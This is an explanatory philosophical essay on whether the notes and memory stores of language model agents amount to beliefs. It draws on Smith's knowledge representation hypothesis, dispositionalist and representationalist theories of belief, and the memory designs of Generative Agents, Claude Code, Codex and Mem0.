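# Do the memory stores of language model agents hold beliefs?

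## What it means for an agent to have a belief written down

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent reads files, runs commands, and chooses each next step based on the results. Many agents keep notes from one job to the next. Suppose an agent maintains the code for a small company's website. Last Tuesday the code's tests failed, and the agent found the cause and added a line to its notes file: "The test database resets every Sunday night; reload the sample data before running the tests." Today is Monday, and somebody gives the agent a new task. It reads the notes, reloads the sample data, and then runs the tests.

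If a human engineer had done this, people would readily say she believed the database resets on Sundays. It is less clear that the agent believes it. If it does, it is unclear whether the line in the file is the belief, part of the belief, or only text that happened to be available when it was useful.

### The model and its stores

The language model inside the agent consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training sets and which stay fixed in ordinary use. Whatever the model can answer without looking anything up, such as the capital of France or how to write a loop in Python, comes from the weights, and last Tuesday's discovery did not change them. At each step, the model produces its next words from the weights and one stretch of text, the context window. So the line about the database could affect Monday's work only because the line, or something derived from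 it, was in the context window. The harness put it there. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands, saves its files and fetches text for it.

A memory store is any text kept outside the model that the agent can read in later work, and an entry is one sentence or short passage in it. There are three kinds of store, which differ mainly in who writes them. Agents write the first kind for themselves, and the model decides what goes in and when. The website agent's file is an example. The second kind is automatic memory records. The harness goes through a conversation, often using another model call, and saves short statements such as "the user is vegetarian" without the agent deciding to make a note. The third kind is document collections, such as manuals, company wikis or web pages, which other people mostly wrote for other purposes. The harness searches these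 and copies promising passages into the context window. Engineers call this retrieval, and they also use it on large sets of notes and records.

Some memory stores are better candidates for belief than others. A wiki of forty thousand pages, most of which the agent will never open, looks more like a library than a set of opinions. Thirty lines that the agent wrote itself and reads at the start of every job are a much better candidate.

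### Knowledge as sentences

The idea of giving a machine its knowledge as sentences is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) described the advice taker, a program McCarthy planned to build with Marvin Minsky. It would hold a list of premises in a formal language, most likely a part of the predicate calculus (the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not"), and draw immediate conclusions from them. If a conclusion was an imperative, the program would carry it out. A person would be able to improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", and would need to know little about how it worked inside.

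McCarthy contrasted this with the learning programs of his day. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting the weights it assigned to various factors in a position, but McCarthy thought no such scheme could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. Networks of artificial nerve cells could in theory produce any behaviour, but a small, interesting change in behaviour had no simple counterpart in the network, so random changes would mostly do damage. Declarative sentences make such changes easier. They can draw on what the program already knows, they have consequences that nobody needs to spell out, and their order matters less, so afterthoughts are easy to add. An engineer today could give the same reasons for giving an agent a notes file. But McCarthy wanted the program to reason from its sentences as well as store them. On his definition, a program had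 common sense if it deduced for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

Two decades later, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) stated the assumption behind this kind of work in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*. He called it the knowledge representation hypothesis and thought that most AI researchers had adopted it. The hypothesis makes two claims about the parts of any "mechanically embodied intelligent process".

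Clause (a), the readability clause, is that outside observers naturally take these parts to represent, as a set of propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits. A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. Clause (b), the causal clause, is that these same parts play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge, regardless of how observers interpret them. In Smith's example, if a process knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, then some part of it represents that fact and helps to cause its answers about where dinosaurs lived and why they might have died out.

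In the causal clause, "formal" means that the machinery responds to the shape of the symbols and not to their meaning. For example, an interpreter for the programming language LISP returns 5 when given 2 + 3, without using the fact that the numeral "2" stands for a number. "Causal" means that the symbols help produce the behaviour, and "essential" adds that the behaviour could not occur without them.

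Either clause can hold without the other. Programmers leave comments in their code, in plain English, to describe what it does, but the program runs the same if someone deletes them. A model's weights determine nearly everything it does, but nobody can read them as sentences. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) makes a similar point with two tiny programs. Both print that snow is white, that grass is green and, wrongly, that the sky is yellow. In one program the answers are inside the printing instructions. The other looks colours up in a separate list of facts, and works out that grass is green from "grass is made of vegetation" and "vegetation is green". An observer could describe either program as believing that the sky is yellow, but only the program with the list has the separate structures that Smith's hypothesis requires. With the list, one can also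 correct the sky's colour with a single statement, explain the answer about grass, or use the same facts for a new task such as listing everything white.

Smith's two clauses are the standard for saying that the memory stores of agents have revived explicit belief. The readability clause requires more than entries in legible English, because the entries must describe knowledge that the agent actually exhibits. If the website agent reads its note and still runs the tests on an empty database, it doesn't have the knowledge that the note is supposed to describe. The causal clause is even harder to meet. If the agent would have reloaded the data without the note, because an error message prompted it or because its weights already favour that precaution, then the note was not essential.

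Agents do not fit Smith's picture well in two respects. First, his hypothesis covers everything an intelligent process knows, whereas most of what an agent knows is in the weights. Smith himself separated a strong version (knowing has to work through representations) from a weak one (it is possible to build something that knows in this way). He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical even of the weak one. Memory stores could at most show that some of an agent's knowledge has the form he described. Second, Smith had in mind a simple interpreter with no information of its own about the subject. An agent's notes are read by a language model, which may have a different answer in its weights, so it may read a note without treating it as true.

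### What philosophers mean by belief

AI researchers tended to write "knowledge" where philosophers would write "belief", and Brachman and Levesque do not distinguish the two. In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. This requires neither doubt nor deep reflection; people believe, for example, that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

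Philosophers draw two distinctions between kinds of belief that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the belief is active at the moment. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. For most of the day this isn't on his mind, and he believes it only dispositionally. When a colleague walks in wearing one and Harry thinks "how hideous", the belief is occurrent. The second is whether the mind holds a separate representation of what the person believes. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets plausibly stores that fact, and so believes it explicitly. They also believe that there are fewer than eleven planets, and fewer than twelve, but it would be odd to suppose that they store a sentence for every number. They believe these things implicitly, meaning they can quickly derive them from something stored.

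If the line about the database is a belief, it is an explicit one. It would be dispositional between jobs and occurrent on Monday morning, when it is in the context window and in use. The agent should then also have some implicit beliefs, such as that tests run on Monday without fresh data will fail, though no entry contains this. Brachman and Levesque give a medical case where the difference between explicit and implicit beliefs matters. A program has stored that a patient is allergic to one drug, and that anybody allergic to it is also allergic to a second. To detect the danger of prescribing the second drug, the program has to combine these two facts, because the patient's recorded allergies include only the first drug.

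Philosophers disagree about what makes any of these states a belief. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that is available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers describe such a representation as a sentence in the "belief box". The box is a metaphor which, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, only marks the difference in function between believing a claim and, say, supposing or imagining it. That difference matters for notes files, which can hold guesses, plans and quotations next to statements of fact, all in the same plain text.

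According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be inclined to act and react in certain ways, whatever goes on inside. Schwitzgebel, who defends this view, gives the example of beer in the fridge in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). You believe it is there if you go to the fridge when you want a beer, say "yes" when asked whether there is any, feel surprised if the shelf is empty, and so on. Someone can fit this profile only partly, so there are in-between cases of believing, just as some people are only somewhat extraverted.

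Interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also explains belief through patterns of behaviour, but ties it to how an outside observer can make sense of them. On Dennett's version, a system believes that a hurricane is coming if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires, captures a pattern in what it does, such as boarding up windows and stocking up on food, that a description of its physics or design would leave out.

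In the case of the website agent, a representationalist would ask whether the line in the file plays the belief role, and if so might call the line the belief. A dispositionalist would ask whether the agent's behaviour is consistent across many situations, and would treat the file as at most part of the explanation for that behaviour. If the agent reloads the data but says on another occasion that the database never resets, Schwitzgebel's view suggests an in-between case, while a representationalist could say that the agent has two contradictory beliefs.

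### Why trained weights seemed to leave no place for beliefs

The networks that McCarthy had passed over eventually became the dominant approach, and language models are networks of this kind. Training uses an enormous number of examples and adjusts a great many weights slightly after each batch. No step in this process writes a sentence down. The weights that produce an answer about Paris also help produce answers about Peru, and one cannot delete a line from them as one can from a notes file.

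Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that there are no beliefs if human memory turns out to work like a certain kind of network, one with no identifiable part for each proposition. Everyday psychology, they said, treats beliefs as discrete states that have a meaning and that cause behaviour and further beliefs. A person can therefore lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A conclusion can also be traced to particular beliefs. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel, where the butler claims to have spent the evening, is closed for the season, and that the morning train the butler claims to have taken is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he reasoned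 from the hotel, from the train or from both. In a network of the kind described, there seem to be no such facts. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory works this way, and whether today's language models are networks of this kind is a further question.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" contrasts connectionist networks with older psychological models. In some of these older models, beliefs are strings of symbols in long-term memory, and the system activates one by moving it into the small working memory of a central processor. An agent with a notes file does something very similar when it loads an entry into its context window. In one of the paper's examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and deleting one line from the file would reproduce this. The example of Inspector Clouseau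 is harder to reproduce. He has two beliefs that could each lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, but it may be that only one of them did. An agent's entries are separate in the file, but once several are in the context window they act through the same weights, together with everything else there, so their separation on disk does not settle which of them produced the action.

### Which evidence bears on the question

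The code of a harness and the files it keeps show what the entries look like, who writes them, and whether a given entry could have reached the model. Only a controlled experiment can show whether the entry made a difference once it got there. Researchers change or delete the entry, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Experiments can also test parts of the belief role other than guiding action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as typically answering to evidence and serving as fixed points in reasoning, so researchers can test what happens to an old entry when contrary information comes in, and whether the agent can combine two entries that it stored months apart.

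Records of agents in everyday use show what their memory stores contain, which laboratory tasks may misrepresent. They are weaker evidence of what a stored note causes an agent to do, because they don't show what the agent would have done without it.

An entry that meets both of Smith's clauses could still be only a very useful note rather than a belief. If it is a belief, it could be the model's or that of some larger system. The evidence on both questions is philosophical argument. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences of some agents are beliefs. Philosophers have also long debated when something outside the head can be part of a belief, using the example of Otto, an imaginary man who relies on a notebook because his memory is failing.

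## How agents write, find and read their stored notes

A freelance designer has an agent that looks after her accounts. One of her clients emails: "Our finance team closes the books mid-month, so please get your invoices to us by the 15th." The agent adds an entry to its memory store: "The client's invoices are due on the 15th." A few weeks later, in a new conversation, the designer asks the agent what she has to do this week.

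The entry can help only if it gets from the store into the context window. First, a model has to turn the email into a sentence, and the harness has to save it, often with extra data for finding it again. When the new request comes in, the harness or the model has to pick this entry from the others. The harness then copies it into the context window, where the model reads it together with everything else there. Later, the agent or a person may correct or delete the entry. Most of this is ordinary software, so anyone with the code and the documentation can see how it works without running an experiment.

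The agent already loses some of the email's content when it writes the entry. The entry leaves out the email's explanation of why the date matters, and it doesn't make clear whether the 15th is the day the designer must send her invoices or the day the client must pay them. If the harness doesn't keep the email, the agent has only the entry to use in later conversations.

### The memory stream

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described an early design that many others have copied. They built a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Each character had a memory stream, a list of its experiences in English, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". Each record also included when it was created and when the harness last retrieved it. A full stream didn't fit into the context window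 and might have distracted the model anyway, so the harness scored every record and selected the highest-scoring ones for each step.

The score has three parts:

- Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the record. At that rate it halves about every 138 hours, or a little under six days.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The harness gets it by asking the model, when it creates the record, how "poignant" the memory is. Cleaning up the room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
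- Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The harness calculates it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from text.

The harness rescales each part so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then it adds them up:

score = a₁ × recency + a₂ × importance + a₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the a's) to 1. The highest-scoring records that fit go into the context window.

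Suppose the designer's agent worked this way and had only three records. She asks, "When does the client need the next invoice?" The inputs are invented, but the calculation is the one in the paper. Each cell with an arrow gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The client's invoices are due on the 15th | 240 | 0.30 → 0 | 4 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.33 |
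| The client threatened to end the contract | 120 | 0.55 → 0.36 | 8 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 1.61 |
| The client replied to an email about fonts | 2 | 0.99 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.40 → 0 | 1.00 |

Only the invoice entry answers the question, but it ranks second. If the context window had room for only one record, it would contain the threat and not the date. Real context windows hold far more than one record, but there are also far more entries in a real stream that could outrank the relevant one.

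If the harness had also retrieved the invoice entry 24 hours ago for some other task, the entry's raw recency would be 0.89 and its score would rise to 2.10, against 1.25 for the threat and still 1.00 for the fonts. The entry's text is the same in both cases. An entry stays easy to retrieve as long as tasks keep retrieving it, and otherwise becomes harder to retrieve over time. Because of the rescaling, an entry's score also depends on the other records. The threat loses its 0.36 for recency in the second case, although nothing about that record has changed.

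This alone is no reason to deny that the entry is a belief, since people also forget dates they haven't needed lately. But it means that a list of an agent's entries is a poor guide to which ones the agent will act on.

The stream also contains conclusions. The harness starts a step called reflection whenever the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It gives the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves records for each question and prompts the model for insights, along with the numbers of the supporting records, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification ...". The harness saves each insight as a new record with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it. The designer's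 agent might conclude through reflection that the client is strict about deadlines.

Reflection looks a bit like McCarthy's plan for a program that draws conclusions from its premises, but no rule of logic guarantees that the insight follows. The pointers are only the model's own account of which records led to the insight. All the retrieved records were in the context window when the model wrote the insight, and any of them could have influenced it. So the pointers may not settle which beliefs led to the conclusion, which was also unclear in the case of Inspector Clouseau.

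The same stream stores plans, such as Klaus's plan to read and take notes at his desk for 180 minutes from 9am. It also stores the phrases of the short biography that Park and colleagues wrote for each character before its first day, such as "John Lin loves his family very much". The harness scores all of these with one formula. If the stream is a belief box, it also contains intentions and statements that the character did not write.

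Sometimes the model that acts reads only a summary of the stored records. When a character had to decide whether to react to something, the harness retrieved records with two queries, had the model summarise the results, and put the summary in the prompt for the decision.

Although the town itself is now a historical system, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) report in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that most retrieval-based memories still use its scoring method. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also uses it to simulate social events, giving its agents a memory bank with importance ratings from a model and a weighted retrieval score. Park and colleagues also found in an experiment that their characters became less believable without access to parts of the stream.

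### Searching by meaning

Many systems that search document collections use relevance alone. A trained network turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

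Suppose the client's deadline is in a forty-page handbook for suppliers. Before anyone asks a question, the harness splits the handbook into passages, computes a vector for each, and saves the vectors next to the text. When the designer asks "When should I bill them?", the harness computes a vector for her question, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and copies their text into the context window. Her question shares no significant word with "Invoices must arrive by the 15th", but the two vectors would probably be close. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, retrieval-augmented generation, as two operations on a string, first adding a retrieved passage to the question and then letting the model continue the longer string with an answer.

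Embeddings are less good at telling apart names and codes, such as two invoice numbers, so engineers often add a keyword search. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Sheverev and colleagues compared eight memory and retrieval systems, including one of their own, on questions about research papers. On a set of 252 papers full of distinctive model names and settings, adding BM25 to embedding search made more difference than anything else they tried.

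The amount of text that the harness retrieves can matter even more. On a second set, of 81 papers, a system called Graphiti won clearly, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When the researchers limited every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti came last with 5.27 out of ten, though it had the same papers to draw on, while a simple embedding search scored 7.25. So how much an agent appears to know from its store depends partly on the harness's retrieval limit.

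Retrieving every entry doesn't solve the problem, because an entry can reach the context window and still have little effect. Sheverev and colleagues point out that models tend to use the beginning and end of a long context well and to lose information in the middle.

Neither kind of search checks whether a passage is true. If last year's handbook gave the 10th as the deadline and this year's gives the 15th, the two passages will be almost equally similar to the designer's question, and the harness may well copy both. Searching by vector also fits oddly with Smith's readability clause, because people can read the sentence about the deadline but not the numbers that determine whether the search returns it.

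Embedding search is still widely used to find both documents and automatically saved memories. Mem0, a popular memory framework, uses it to find the short facts that a model has extracted from conversations.

### Directories of plain files

Two of the main coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keep their notes in ordinary text files. The idea that an agent should manage its own memory goes back to MemGPT, a 2023 system that copied how operating systems move data between fast and slow storage.

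Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a tool that lets Claude, Anthropic's language model, request six operations on a directory: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. Claude writes out a request, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result as text, so Claude never accesses the disk directly. Anthropic's system also adds an instruction to the prompt, in capitals, to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The prompt also includes a warning that Claude's context may be reset at any moment and that Claude could then lose any progress it hasn't recorded.

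With this tool, the designer's agent would ask for a list of files, perhaps see one called clients.md, and ask to view it. The application would send back the file's lines, including the one about the 15th. The tool doesn't score the files, so the model chooses what to open, largely from the file names, and might miss a deadline in a file called misc.md. Everything the model learns about a file comes through the application. "Claude reads whatever text your tool result contains," Anthropic tells developers, who are free to change the format of what they return. If a bug in the application changed the 15th to the 16th, the model would have no other way to read the original.

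Claude Code uses two kinds of memory file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. People write the CLAUDE.md files, which mostly contain instructions. The model writes the other kind, called auto memory, which consists of an index named MEMORY.md and separate files on particular topics. At the start of every session the harness loads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The invoice entry is therefore in the context window every time if it is on line 40, but the model has to look for it if it is on line 240 or in a topic file. Users can open and edit any of these files.

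In Codex, the harness produces the notes, rather than the agent as it works. OpenAI's user guide, *Memories*, explains that Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns the useful parts into memory files in the background. The notes that accompany the source code, also titled *Memories* (2026), describe two phases. First, a model extracts a memory from each past conversation. The harness then ranks these memories by how often they have been used, leaves out any unused for too long, and starts a separate agent to merge the rest into shared files. The blog guide *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026) adds that Codex puts a summary of 5,000 tokens (word pieces) into every session and runs a plain text search on its longer MEMORY.md file if the summary isn't enough.

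If the designer used a system like this, one model call would handle the email, another would write "The client's invoices are due on the 15th", and a third might later reword that note. This would make it harder to say that the agent formed a belief when it read the email.

How well a model uses stored notes depends partly on its training. In *mem-agent* (2025), the AI company Dria describes how it trained a small open model to look things up in a directory of linked notes, to update them, and to ask when they didn't contain the answer. On 57 test tasks, the model scored 39.3% before this training and about 75% after it. Only the weights had changed, while the tools and the format of the notes were the same. Dria wrote the tasks itself and there weren't many, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the gap is large.

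### Correcting and deleting entries

Suppose the client moves the deadline to the 20th. With Anthropic's tool, the model would send the application a request to replace "due on the 15th" with "due on the 20th". The application searches for exactly those characters. If it can't find them, or finds them more than once, it returns an error message and changes nothing. This step is as mechanical as anything in Smith's account. But it changes only one line, so if another file contains "bill the client by mid-month", that sentence stays the same until the model finds and edits it.

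Other designs handle the change differently. The memory stream only adds records, so it stores the new deadline alongside the old one, and the two compete for retrieval. Mem0 has a model compare new facts with stored ones and update those that conflict. Graphiti keeps both deadlines and records when each was valid, so an agent can still find out what the deadline was in February. A-MEM links notes together, and when an agent adds a note, a model rewrites the descriptions and tags of the older notes connected to it. The surveys that Sheverev and colleagues reviewed agree that keeping entries up to date remains one of the hardest parts of agent memory.

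Deleting one line from a notes file resembles Henry's forgetting where his car keys are only if nothing else in the store depends on that line. If the invoice entry were deleted, the store would still contain the conclusion that the client is strict about deadlines, along with any summary that an earlier model call had based on the entry.

### The same fact in a symbolic program

Sumers and colleagues compare language agents with production systems, an older kind of AI program made of rules that each have a condition and an action. They give the example of a simple thermostat from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. One of its rules is to turn the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Later systems such as Soar kept many such rules in long-term memory and checked their conditions against a working memory, which held a description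 of the current situation.

A program like this could store the deadline as due(client_invoice, 15). A rule could make it send a reminder whenever the store contains due(x, d) and today's date is d minus 3. On the 12th, the program matches the stored expression to the pattern, fills in x and d, and sends the reminder.

Renaming a term shows how this differs from a language agent. If a programmer replaces "due" with "g17" everywhere in the facts and rules, the program behaves exactly as before, because the English word was there for human readers. If somebody makes the same change throughout an agent's notes, the model will probably have to guess what the entries mean, because it learned how to use "due" from its training text and has never come across "g17" in that role.

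A language model handles paraphrase better than the symbolic program does. "They want our bills by mid-month" doesn't fit the pattern in the rule, so the symbolic program would do nothing with it. A language model will usually interpret it sensibly. It may also suggest sending the invoice on Friday because the 15th is a Sunday, which the symbolic program could do only if someone had written a rule about weekends.

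The model is more flexible than the rule but less reliable, since the rule sends the reminder every time its condition holds. Anthropic warns users that Claude treats memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", that vague instructions work less consistently than specific ones, and that Claude may pick one arbitrarily if two instructions contradict each other. Claude Code users who need something to happen every time can instead write a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. A hook works like the thermostat's rule, while a sentence in a memory file works only if the model reads it and responds to it. Sumers and colleagues call language models "probabilistic production systems" for this reason, and they think the models' main disadvantage compared with readable rules is that their weights are opaque.

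The agent still relies heavily on the stored sentence. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare memory stores to shopping lists. A list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it on paper, without improving anybody's memory. The designer's agent can't produce the client's deadline from its weights, since nobody published it, but it can easily use the date once it is in the context window. Zhou and colleagues mean this as an engineering principle and take no position on whether such a list is literally part of a mind.

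### How far inspection can take Smith's two clauses

All three designs seem at first to satisfy the readability clause easily, since anyone can open the store and find sentences about invoices in it. The model also depends on the ordinary meanings of the English words, as people do, whereas in the symbolic program the English is only there for outside observers. In this respect the entries are better candidates than the symbols Smith had in mind.

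The clause, however, is about knowledge that the whole process exhibits. The stores also contain plans, instructions, outdated facts and conclusions that a model drew, and the format of an entry often doesn't show which it is. One exception is a system called Hindsight, which keeps facts about the world, experiences, observations and opinions in separate networks. But the label "opinion" shows only how the system filed an entry, and the model could still treat that entry as established fact when reading it.

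The formal part of the causal clause raises few problems. A language model receives text as a sequence of numbered tokens and does arithmetic on them, so it responds to the form of the symbols, just as LISP does. But Smith's picture also suggests that one can trace how a particular symbol leads to a particular action, and here one can do so only until the model starts reading. Every step up to then is recorded, including the score, the search result and the file the model opened, but the model then processes the entry together with everything else in the context window.

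Inspection can sometimes show that an entry had no effect. For example, Claude Code removes certain comments when it loads CLAUDE.md files, so that people can leave notes for each other there. If the invoice deadline is in such a comment and the model never opens the file directly, the comment can't be the reason for a reminder. An entry also had no effect if it always scored too low to be retrieved and nothing derived from it reached the model.

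Showing that an entry did play such a role is much harder. Suppose that on the 12th the agent tells the designer to send her invoice, and we can see from the logs that the entry about the 15th was in the context window. Last month's invoice may have been there too, with the same deadline on it, and the model might have used that instead. The model might mention its notes in the reminder, as Codex can when it cites a memory, but a model can cite an entry that made no difference to what it did. The harness and its files would look the same whether or not the entry made a difference. An experiment that deletes the entry would also have to delete anything derived from it, such as a summary or a reflection.

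## The argument that stored sentences are beliefs

The logs can't show that the entry about the 15th produced the designer's reminder. But some philosophers think the design of such agents is already good reason to call their entries beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for this as a step toward a claim about whether an agent's life can go well or badly. Their main examples are the characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town. They compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex and describe the files around it as a record of what the agent believes, wants, plans and has observed.

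They say that the best candidate for an agent's believing a claim P is having a declarative sentence with that content in its memory stream. For desires, the sentence is "You desire that P". They then go through the main theories of belief, starting with those that require the least internal structure in a believer, and conclude that agents like these can have beliefs according to almost all of them.

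The argument conflates the claim that the agent has beliefs with the claim that those beliefs are the sentences in its store. Most of the argument supports only the first claim, and an agent could have many beliefs without any of them being stored sentences.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with a view they call narrow dispositionalism, which defines a belief as a set of dispositions to act and to get into other mental states, without mentioning conscious experience. On Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe that P if you are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. You desire that P if you are inclined to act in ways that would bring P about if your beliefs were true. On Ruth Barcan Marcus's simpler version, you believe something if you are disposed to act as if it were so, given your desires,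 needs and circumstances.

Stalnaker's two definitions refer to each other, so nobody can test for a single belief in isolation. The test is whether the agent's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. The designer's agent seems to do reasonably well. If it wants her to be paid on time, a reminder on the 12th makes sense for a deadline on the 15th but not for one on the 5th. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own example is the character whose biography gave her the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. They write that she met every resident of the town, invited them and asked what activities they would like. This overstates her success, since Park and colleagues found that only about half of the 25 characters had heard of the party by the end of the simulation, but her behaviour was still complex and had an obvious purpose.

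The entry is still not the belief itself. Suppose a second agent's model learned the client's deadline in training, and the agent behaves the same way with an empty store. By Stalnaker's definition, both agents have the same belief. Now suppose an entry always ranks too low for the harness to retrieve. The sentence is in the file, but the agent isn't disposed to remind anyone of the deadline, so it has no belief about it. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules bond, but its fragility is its disposition to break if dropped. The entry helps explain the belief roughly as the bonds explain the fragility, though it explains less, because the belief also depends on the weights and the harness.

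Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the state of having the sentence "is accompanied by" the right dispositions. A strict dispositionalist would say that the dispositions are the belief and the sentence accompanies them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a belief is whatever inner state underlies the dispositions. The sentence would then be part of the belief, but so would a model that can read it.

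Interpretationism leads to much the same conclusion. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything a speaker believes, and Dennett counts any system whose behaviour we predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The party again fits, because without that goal little connects the character's many conversations that day. But the interpreter never has to read the file. If she does, its entries are evidence of what the agent believes, and where they conflict with what the agent does, she has to explain the conflict or go with the behaviour. Park and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed the invited characters who had stayed away from the party. Four of them expressed interest in going but did not plan to go on the day.

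The standard is also low. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's view even a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, could have beliefs without notes. But notes can keep a pattern of behaviour going. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that we often attribute beliefs because of stable behaviour over time, as with a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal agriculture. A model with no store begins each conversation from the same weights, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a bare model has desires stable enough to count as an agent. With a store, the designer's agent can treat the 15th as the deadline in March, April and May. So a dispositionalist has a reason to care about memory stores without identifying beliefs with entries.

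Wide dispositionalism, Schwitzgebel's view, adds conscious experiences to the list, such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge. On this view, agents that feel nothing can be at most borderline believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require experience, and that Schwitzgebel has, as far as they know, offered no argument that his version explains more than the narrow one. They add that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

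The alien example shows that our usual grounds for attributing beliefs don't require us to first settle whether the believer is conscious. It is less clear whether we would still attribute full beliefs to the aliens after learning that they felt nothing at all, and that is the case that matters for Schwitzgebel. In any event, the borderline verdict is mild, and it concerns the agent's overall profile rather than its files.

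### Fodor's three conditions

Of all these theories, representationalism is the one on which a stored sentence could itself be a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most associated with the view. A psychological theory is a theory of beliefs and desires if it posits states that

- are semantically evaluable, meaning that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied;
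- have causal powers;
- largely conform to the generalisations implicit in everyday psychology.

The entry "The client's invoices are due on the 15th" is true or false, so it seems to meet the first condition. Whether the entry has meaning only because people gave English words their meanings is a separate dispute. But suppose a harness puts the words "This is no longer the case:" in front of every entry more than a year old. An old entry that reads "Invoices are due on the 10th" would then lead the agent to act as if the 10th were not the deadline. If such an entry is a belief at all, its content depends on both the words in the file and what the harness does with them.

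On the second condition, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the presence of a sentence in an agent's memory "plays a direct causal role" in the agent's behaviour. This is clearly true of memory streams in general, but harder to establish for a particular entry on a particular day. "Direct" is too strong for cases where Park and colleagues' harness gave the acting model only a summary. The first two conditions are also easy to meet together. A road sign that reads "Bridge closed" is true or false and makes drivers turn round, but nobody thinks it is a belief.

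So the argument depends mostly on the third condition. The generalisations Fodor had in mind are familiar. Someone who wants to be paid, and thinks they must invoice by the 15th to get paid, will tend to do so unless something more important comes up. Someone who learns that the deadline has moved to the 20th will stop acting on the old date. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the third condition with little more than the remark that one can reason about an agent's behaviour from its beliefs and desires. Language agents plausibly fit the first generalisation, but it is doubtful that they fit the second, because an agent's memory stream keeps the old deadline alongside the new one and the agent may retrieve either.

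According to Shea's *Representation and Agency*, if having a representation is a matter of displaying a pattern of behaviour, an agent's representations must be somewhat coherent, or there would be no pattern. If representations are real internal states, they don't have to be coherent, but Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep them so. On this account, two contradictory entries can both be representations, but they look less like beliefs if nothing in the system ever works to reconcile them. Fodor's phrase "largely true" allows some inconsistency, and people contradict themselves too. Only experiments can show how much inconsistency would have to be allowed for agents.

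### Is English the agents' language of thought?

After applying Fodor's three conditions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis: "their language of thought is English!" They don't develop the remark, but it commits them to much more than the conditions do.

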